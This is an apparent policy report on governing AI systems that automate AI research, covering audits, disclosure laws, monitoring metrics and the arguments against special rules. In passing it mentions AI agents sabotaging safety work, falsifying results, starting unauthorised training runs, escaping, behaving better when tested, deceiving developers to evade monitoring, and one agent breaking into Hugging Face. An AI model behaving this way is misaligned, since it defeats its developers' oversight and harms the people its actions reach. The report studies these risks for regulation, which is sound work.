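Threshold Two concerns danger more than the division of labour. Developers reach it when agents can quickly make AI systems capable of catastrophe, for example within a year, with little compute and little human help. The workshop defined catastrophe as disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. "Little compute" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time, and "little help" means a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that developers may never reach this threshold, because improvement through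 software alone may be slow or expensive.

| Ready by | What developers should do | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold One | Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and assure their safety | Agents sabotage safety work or falsify results |
| Threshold One | Have tools that detect serious misuse of compute by internal agents | Agents start unauthorised training runs or dangerous research |
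| Threshold Two | Rapidly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models in internal use | Capabilities outrun the government's response |
| Threshold Two | Secure critical software against theft by people or AI systems | Stolen or escaped systems go on improving elsewhere |

Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A legislature could not simply copy the wording of Threshold One, because no company will give up its agents or dismiss half its researchers to find out which loss hurts more. A regulator would have to rely on estimates. Some developers may already have crossed the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised.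 Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, which would make the protections for Threshold One late at any company that has crossed it.

They also suggested that government officials could continuously evaluate models in internal use, interview or survey technical staff, and seek new legal powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it.

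### Auditing what people understand

The first safeguard in the table is for developers to understand their own systems. Clymer and colleagues offered no way to check this, but Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent experts, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. The work stops if they cannot explain it.

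There are signs that people who use AI are coming to understand their work less well. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that people were losing both the ability and the will to "take true ownership" of model-driven research, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

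Bodkin and colleagues looked for a wider trend in 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the 2024 rate where the researchers detected no AI use, and to 36% where they did. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that got some human review stayed at about 80%. Among 42 accounts that submit changes in very large numbers, the share fell from about half to below 30%.

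The fall in comments per line of code is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reviewer who wrote as many comments as ever on nearly three times as much code would also show a steep drop. Public projects may differ from the private work of frontier developers. Still, the figures are consistent with the worry that people now approve more code than they read closely.

An audit examines a "contribution", a piece of work with its own purpose, such as a new dataset, a finished experiment or a change to a training method. A contribution may contain hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did. The auditors first spend weeks learning the company's systems, then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team tripling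 its output while its reviewers comment less. They prepare in secret, and the team learns of the audit only shortly before a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. In the meeting, team members may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers.

Bodkin and colleagues would require contributors to understand some things more deeply than others. Contributors must deeply understand the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it. They must also know the main findings and the analysis of results well. They need only a limited understanding of the model's internal workings, because nobody in the industry can fully explain why a trained network behaves as it does. No single person has to know everything, but for each important question, at least one of the people responsible must have an adequate answer.

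The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a gap in a less critical area. A single critical gap results in a failure. The team must then stop developing the contribution, and the company may not release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified a remedy. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator if the law required the audits, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, so they have less reason to hide what they do not know.

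The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, *n* random audits catch at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. When only 5% would fail, 17 audits give a chance of about 58%, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. A modest audit programme can therefore detect a breakdown in understanding across a company, but it could easily miss one confined to a single team unless the auditors also follow up on warning signs.

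### How one training change could pass or fail

Suppose a company wants to make reinforcement learning cheaper. An engineer gives the problem to a group of agents on Friday. By Monday they have made several hundred runs and recommend a small change. The training program will leave out any attempt by the model that exceeds a task's time limit, instead of scoring it as a failure. Training needs less compute, test scores rise slightly, and the change passes all the automatic checks. The engineer reads the agents' two-page summary and approves the change.

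The auditors select it because every later model will depend on it. The engineer is the only person responsible, so no colleague can supply missing details. An auditor asks which tasks most often run out of time. According to the records, they are tasks in which the model is supposed to stop and ask a person for permission, because waiting for a reply takes so long. The new method has removed most of these tasks from training.

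In one version of the story, the engineer knows this. Before approving the change, the engineer noticed the missing attempts, confirmed with a test that the resulting model still asked for permission as often as before, and recorded the decision. When asked why the test scores rose, the engineer guesses and admits to not knowing. The contribution still passes, because that question is about the network's inner workings. It could pass even if the test of the model's behaviour was badly designed, because Bodkin and colleagues treat errors of scientific judgement as a matter for recommendations, so long as the people responsible understand what they did.

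In the other version, the code is identical, but the engineer says that attempts over the limit still count as failures. The auditor asks to see where this happens, and the engineer cannot find it. The contribution fails, although the engineer described its purpose and general design correctly. Work on the method stops, and no model that depends on it may go into use until the engineer can explain what the program drops, the company has dealt with the effects, and the auditors have checked both. If the company has already trained a large model this way, it may have to train it again. Reading the code the night before the meeting should not have helped the engineer, because the auditors grade what the engineer understood when approving the change.

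Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar invented case, in which a team explains its experiment-running system well until a follow-up question exposes a fault. A run that stops early gets a partial score and can outrank runs that finished. Human reviewers had approved every change, and an auditor working from a fixed list of questions might have missed the fault too.

### What the conditions would cost

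The audits would take little of a frontier developer's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to set up access and train the auditors. Delays to research would be a greater burden. Agents may produce in a weekend what an engineer needs a week to understand, so a company that took the audits seriously would have to slow its agents enough for people to keep up. Supporters of the rule want this slowdown, but it would remove part of the advantage companies seek by automating research.

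A delay does less harm to a developer if its competitors must also wait. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer, but it would only keep the new model out of research on its successors, and developers could keep using older models. A law could make all American developers wait, but they could still lose ground to Chinese ones unless China adopted similar limits or export controls slowed its companies.

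### Who would write and enforce the rules

Critics also ask whether the leading companies would shape the conditions to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal came from the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In November, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for developers that can afford large legal teams let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out, Freedom Bunker reported. Le Pogam also thought that Amodei had considered at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have power over it.

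Rules that apply only at the frontier would spare most small companies but burden a challenger that was about to catch up. It would face audits and delays for the first time, while its established rivals already had specialist staff to handle them. The complaint is therefore strongest for the companies most needed to provide competition at the frontier.

The proposals offer some protection against regulatory capture. Bodkin and colleagues favour compulsory audits by outsiders the developer does not choose. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that US states may exceed, and does not want compliance to shield a company from claims for harm. State legislatures and courts could then still act if a federal regulator became too friendly with the industry. Le Pogam's worry about hostile or careless officials needs a different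 remedy, such as a right of appeal and published reasons for each decision. That worry applies even more to a ban that a new department would administer.

### Approval as a formality

A condition can also remain law but lose its effect. thezvi, who supports most of Amodei's principles, doubts that a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. The newsletter cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and keeps a separate policy of its own. Major developers already test their models before release, but the tests may have no consequences. Outside evaluators have received less than the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

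Comprehension audits address this objection directly, because an engineer who signs without reading risks failing in front of experts. But no frontier developer has tried them. Few organisations have the expertise to conduct them, and those that do depend largely on the developers' voluntary cooperation. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a trial found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to expose the gaps.

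Supporters of a ban think even an honest audit would test the wrong thing. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Casar repeated that the law must forbid AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Engineers might be able to explain every step of a training method and still not know what tendencies the finished model has. An audit in the example above could expose the missing tasks, but not a habit of deception that arose for reasons nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit and describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, for use alongside technical methods of containing untrustworthy AI.

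On one point, they also nearly agree with supporters of a ban. They would require human oversight of self-improving AI, and so prohibit a closed loop, until a developer can present a strong safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe without that oversight. Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, they would allow research in which AI does most of the work, as long as people could show that they understood it.

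## The case for monitoring and disclosure first

Any limit on AI research automation has to be based on measurements, and governments have few. The US government has no reliable way to track how fast developers are handing research over to AI, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from the congressman's office. Supporters of monitoring think a government with so little information would probably set a limit in the wrong place, so they want governments to require reports from companies first and decide on limits once the reports come in. Some supporters expect that strict limits will eventually be needed, while others hope the reports will show that such limits are unnecessary.

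### Why rules about release miss internal use

Many product rules apply when a company sells something, which suits goods that can do little harm before they leave the factory. AI research automation happens before a sale. Suppose a company finishes model A in January, uses it until June to help build model B, and releases only B. A government test before release would examine B in June, but nobody outside the company would have examined A.

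In the United States, a federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, says basic questions about the framework remain.

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to the administration three times about what its oversight might miss. In May he asked what the government needs to know "even before models are publicly or externally deployed" and what would happen if a company declined to share it, according to *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), from his office. In June, days after the executive order, he wrote in support of it but urged agencies to consider the risk that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention, and to account for it in any voluntary testing, Bloomberg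 Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported. Banks saw the order, which concerns cybersecurity, as a blueprint for dealing with other national security risks.

By August he had an example. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, and it did not realise that its own agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Banks's third letter, published as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), takes a name for the gap from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank: the "undisclosed models loophole". Banks asked when companies expect AI to accelerate AI research substantially. He also asked how a "FINRA for AI" would deal with internal models. (FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision.)

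In May, Banks wrote that the United States must build AI that outperforms people at AI research before China does, and he does not want American companies to slow down. Monitoring appeals to him partly because a government that wants to win this race needs to know how far its own companies have got.

### What each measurement would show

Participants in the Georgetown workshop wanted several kinds of evidence, because each has different faults. Some of it concerns abilities that any demanding job requires, such as finishing tasks that take people months, handling "messy" tasks with vague goals, and learning new skills while working. Gains in these abilities could give early warning. But Toner and colleagues found few good measures of them apart from task length, which METR tracks, and even good measures would not show whether anyone was using AI for research.

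Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can cover AI research directly. The workshop arranged them in levels, from software engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a research strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and realistic ones would need copies of a company's code and research records. Benchmark scores might therefore show little about the last stage of automation until shortly before it was complete. Tracking how fast models improve at the lower levels would help, but only if the upper levels are not much harder.

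The most direct evidence is inside the companies. A shift in a developer's spending from staff to AI agents would show where its managers expected to get results, and the size of the tasks they delegated would show how far they trusted the agents. A longer wait between internal use and release could mean that research had become a model's most valuable use, or just that safety testing was slow. Layoffs of junior engineers could show that a company expected to automate their work soon, but AI might reduce people's role in research long before any layoffs. If researchers kept finding new tasks that only they could do, people would seem more likely to have a lasting role. The workshop also favoured tracking how quickly training methods improve and asking researchers for their impressions, which are easy to collect but sometimes wrong.

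Even good data might not settle whether automation leads to rapid acceleration or a plateau. The workshop found that people who expect either outcome can explain away contrary evidence. This weakens the argument for delaying a decision until the evidence is clear, but not the argument for collecting evidence.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Some track AI's share of the research. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets.

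| Metric | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether models could do work such as replicating a paper | Tests are tidier than real research, and answers may leak into training data |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything to what AI does alone | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
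| Planted sabotage | How often a company's checks catch a model told to subvert research | It does not show whether a model would try this unprompted |
| Tests for deception, cheating and sabotage | How much checking a model needs | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | The cause may be better data or larger training runs, not automation |
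| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up each kind of work | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from doing research to directing and reviewing AI | A change in company priorities can look the same |
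| Defects in AI's work | Whether review is keeping up | Faults that nobody finds do not count |
| Real attempts to subvert research | Whether models sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | A low count may mean poor detection |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether the work needs fewer people | Hiring also follows funding, and may rise until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Division of compute | Whether more chips are running the company's own agents | Customer demand also changes the division |
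| Compute's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from people to machines | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| List of AI permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The spending figure can easily mislead on its own. It is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. A company that spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on everything else has a share of 60%. If it doubles its compute budget to pay for a bigger training run, the share rises to 75%, even if people are doing as much of the research as before.

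Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together. A larger role for AI in major decisions and a rise in defects in its work would be more worrying together than either would be alone. But many of the metrics record automation that has already happened, and combining them does not solve that problem. Combined metrics could also miss the automation of a bottleneck. If progress depends on a single task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, automating that task could speed everything up while barely changing the figures.

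### From informal sharing to a legal duty

The workshop participants disagreed about whether reporting should be compulsory. Some with government experience said companies already share information informally and willingly. A legal duty could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers a say in each disclosure. It could also lock in a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. Governments can instead make informal requests, invite testimony and form partnerships with companies. If these fail, Toner and colleagues suggest using existing powers such as the Defense Production Act, a US law that gives the government authority over industry for national defence.

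They also suggest giving the government detailed reports in confidence and the public a more general version. Chan and colleagues also favour confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals. They single out four of the metrics for governments: AI's role in major decisions, attempts to subvert research, how compute is divided, and compute's share of spending.

Employees are another source of information, but most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, so a researcher who sees something dangerous but lawful may stay silent. The workshop therefore proposed protections specifically for staff at frontier developers. It also recommended emergency plans in case capabilities improve suddenly, and raised the option of using intelligence agencies to monitor foreign companies that share no information.

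### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

In August 2026 George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed making part of this programme law. Their bill in the US House of Representatives, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would give new tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers.

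The bill would first require NIST's director to assess trends in AI capabilities that might contribute to scientific breakthroughs, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. The director could use anything developers disclosed, along with other sources.

The bill would also bar the director from agreeing to evaluate a frontier model before release unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to build that model. The bill gives examples of what to request: any metric the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate.

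Finally, each evaluation would have to test whether the model itself can carry out AI research autonomously.

The estimate of unreviewed work is the most useful of these because it helps show who is in control. A company reveals much more about this by saying that nobody reviewed half of its AI-written code than by saying only that AI wrote 80% of its code.

But the bill does not require any developer to sign an agreement. A company that disliked the questions could refuse to sign, and since the director could no longer offer simpler terms, the government might lose tests it gets today. The bill also sets no penalty for a poor answer and does not say what should happen after a worrying one. It covers evaluations before release, so a model that a company kept for itself would not be tested, although the disclosures might reveal its work once a later model came up for evaluation. The bill,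 H.R. 10180, is listed as introduced in PolicyRisk's legislative tracker entry, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*.

### What California and New York require

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

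In both laws, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a new model only when others can use it. Other provisions cover internal use. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

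The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer may choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

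None of these provisions on internal use requires companies to report how far AI has automated their research. A company could comply by reporting that it saw little catastrophic risk, without revealing whether AI did a tenth of its research or nine-tenths.

California's whistleblower rules leave a similar gap. They protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed that nobody was reviewing the agents' work might not qualify, although other California law would protect them for reporting a violation.

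New York may be able to ask about automation without passing another law. New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement with all the information the regulator requires. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, can also make rules. According to BillTrack50's summary of the legislation, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

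### The attempt to override state laws

Congress could take these powers away but has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, House Republican leaders gave up on adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Scalise*, 2025). President Trump then signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funding.

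A more serious proposal came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, though not how people use them. In return, large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the frontier laws of three states. (Illinois has the third.)

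In July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That ban could easily cover a state rule requiring reports on research automation. But on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

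Politics has moved in the states' favour. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some Republicans also oppose a broad federal override of state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules would cost smaller businesses most.

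### Who checks the reports

A disclosure law works poorly if nobody can check what companies disclose. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, addressed this in a two-part essay in early 2026. In the first part, he concluded that automated AI research had begun to some extent and that nobody knew where it would lead. In the second, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, he opposed compulsory safety standards for now. He doubted that officials could design good ones, and expected advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them.

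Ball still thought that developers should not be trusted blindly. He compared the situation to a law that made companies publish their accounts in a world without auditors. SB 53 had already led to a dispute that no trusted body existed to settle. Within a day of OpenAI's release of a coding model that had helped to build itself, a safety group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law.

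Ball proposed that independent private expert bodies, under federal supervision, check whether developers follow their published safety policies and report the results both publicly and privately. These bodies could also advise the government on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security. The checks could start without a new law if insurers refused to cover developers that failed them. Ball said the plan could fail if verification cost new companies too much, the verifiers grew too close to the industry, or the checks became a formality. He also disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance start-up and ties to other organisations in the field.

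Anthropic and OpenAI already do a version of this voluntarily by letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic has given its widest access to several METR staff, and OpenAI has admitted METR and other assessors, each within an agreed scope. The evaluators can publish their findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. These rights matter a great deal for research automation, because the best evidence of how a company has sped up its research is also what its rivals would most like to see. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could see the full evidence, but these arrangements give no regulator a right to it.

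### Reporting a problem without having to act

Suppose a developer's records show that the share of AI work nobody reviews has risen from 10% to 60% in a year, and that defects have doubled. Under SB 53, a state official might read about this in a confidential summary, if the company considered it relevant to catastrophic risk. Neither SB 53 nor the Monitoring Act would let the official order the company to stop. Critics of starting with monitoring say that it only records such problems. Bodkin and colleagues similarly note that Chan and colleagues do not specify what value of their metrics would indicate excessive risk.

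Lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois disclosure laws also want more than disclosure. Their September letter, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, asks developers to negotiate a pacing framework and describes coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Information can also fail to reach the people who might act on it. A June 2026 letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Even well-designed measurements would do little for Congress or the public if the agency did not share them.

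Supporters can answer that disclosure laws create some duties. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty, so a promise in the framework to pause at a certain point becomes enforceable. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also only $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers.

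A better answer is that governments act even when they lack information and settled standards, and then they act badly. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained that the administration's oversight of frontier models was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to Warner's office. Regular reports would give officials a firmer basis for intervening and companies a better idea of when to expect it.

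A legislature could answer much of the objection by deciding in advance what follows each report. It might require a regulator to respond publicly within 60 days, or set a date for a vote on limits. How much delay is safe depends on how fast AI develops. In Ball's most cautious scenario, automated research produces noticeably better models every one or two months. At that pace, a company reporting every three months could develop one to three new models between reports.

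## The case against special rules for AI that builds AI

People who propose bans, conditions or compulsory reports think the automation of AI research needs its own law. Opponents disagree, for largely unrelated reasons. Some see nothing new in using software to build software. Others worry about the harm a delay would do, or think that companies understand the risks better than legislators do. An economist and a legal scholar have argued that a capable AI system might have good reason not to build its successor. Few of these critics oppose all regulation of AI, and some of the best known would accept a law against a closed loop.

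### Regulating what AI does

The first argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A "normal" technology in their sense can still have large effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 conference talk on the pair's AI as Normal Technology site, Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. But he expects its effects to take decades, because organisations must first rebuild their work around it. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they only replaced their steam engines with electric generators. It took about 40 years to work out how to rearrange a factory around the assembly line.

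If AI changes the world through how people use it, regulators can act on that use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters and browser protections work better because they act where the attack happens. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour rules on how people use AI over rules on how companies develop it, except for transparency requirements.

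On this view, a model that writes training code for Anthropic does the same kind of work as one that writes payroll software for a bank. Dean Ball, writing for himself and not for OpenAI, makes a related case in *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, November 2026). He uses "weak recursion" to mean that a technology is a key input in making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. In "strong recursion", a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which Ball thinks has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually specify them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive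 Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

Software engineering is an early test of such automation. In September Narayanan pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Coding and debugging had been only about a third of engineers' work, which also included deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with people doing the work that nobody can specify as a task. Even if AI research ran without people, it might not take off. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

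Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restricting people based on guesses. Forecasts of catastrophe rest on personal judgement, because forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model. Their essay argues that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A sequel from May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, says a measure is harder to justify if it restricts activity because of harm that people anticipate but have not seen, burdens someone other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

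The Sanders and Casar bill has the first feature but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. It has the second if the danger is that criminals might misuse a powerful model, because a ban then burdens the developer for what others would do. It lacks the second if the danger is that a developer might lose control of its own research agents, because the developer is then the one creating the risk.

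The argument from use is weakest in that second case. A company that hands its research to agents is itself using AI, in work where faults matter a great deal. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that such agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised one could subtly influence future systems, long before a filter or a bank's fraud department had anything to detect. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adapt to AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the essay to which their sequel replies, Thompson (2026) accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but thinks it may be justified to keep some products off the market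 when a technology's abilities surprise its own developers.

Narayanan accepts the most important part of this reply. He thinks people can stay in control if they have enough points at which to check and steer the process, and a closed loop could remove those points. He calls such a loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or compute thresholds. His argument therefore counts against a law that covers coding assistants, but hardly against one limited to closed loops. Legislators would still need a workable definition. Jackson takes up that problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

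If AI progress were speeding up sharply, the claim that AI is continuous with older software would be the first to fail. Narayanan says in his talk that the framework applies "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. The pair's advice to strengthen likely targets such as hospitals and power grids would still be sound, but governments would have less time to follow it.

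### What delay would cost

A restriction can also do harm by delaying a medicine or a defence that AI would have made possible. Even Anthropic, which wants the world to have the option of slowing down, expects that AI able to build itself could bring enormous good in science and healthcare. Ball argues that the same abilities are often both dangerous and useful. Skill in designing chemicals could produce new materials as well as poisons, and the medical advances he hopes for depend on the biological skills that worry security experts. When an AI system finds a flaw in software, the flaw was there before, and a hostile government may already know about it.

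Governments have misjudged this balance before. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals hide their communications. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall. They expect AI to help defenders similarly, since a company can use it to find and fix weaknesses before anyone attacks. If a law made models useless for that work, defenders would lose them, but determined attackers would train their own.

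The armed forces have their own reasons to want faster progress. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI more quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, described the emerging capabilities of frontier AI as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Officials who believe that will see delay as a security risk, especially if China does not wait.

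Ball's most awkward point for supporters of a ban is that keeping AI out of AI research could also take it away from the people trying to make AI safer. Every frontier developer relies on increasingly capable AI to monitor its agents, strengthen its security and study how models work inside. An exemption for safety work would help, but inspectors would find it hard to police.

How much harm a rule would do depends on its terms. A ban on closed loops would do little harm today, because no developer is known to run one. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may work on its successor would delay some gains but would not stop hospitals or laboratories from using the models they have. The Sanders and Casar bill could do far more harm, because its ban on precursor traits may cover models already in use.

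The first argument against special rules also weakens this one. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, which is one reason he doubts that a breakthrough inside an AI company would quickly cure diseases. If a drug took two years to discover and twelve to test, patients would still wait twelve years instead of fourteen even if faster AI progress eliminated the discovery stage. The more that obstacles outside the laboratory delay treatments, the less patients lose when AI research slows down. The loss would be larger if AI found treatments that people would never have found, or designed drugs that failed less often in trials.

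If AI development accelerated sharply, each month of delay would mean giving up more progress. But without a delay, each month would also produce systems that people had had less time to understand. A legislator would have to weigh both.

### Who knows enough to write the rules

In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier to know the technology's details, Common Dreams reported. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more carefully that early rules can lock in categories that soon stop fitting the technology. For example, a law that separates fully automated decisions from all others gives companies no credit for new forms of oversight that work without a person approving every step. Applied to AI research, such a law might require an engineer to sign off on each change, even when a good monitoring system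 would catch more faults.

Politics can also distort how officials use what they know. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. The bills in Congress contradict its further claim that no government would even consider rules on misaligned AI.

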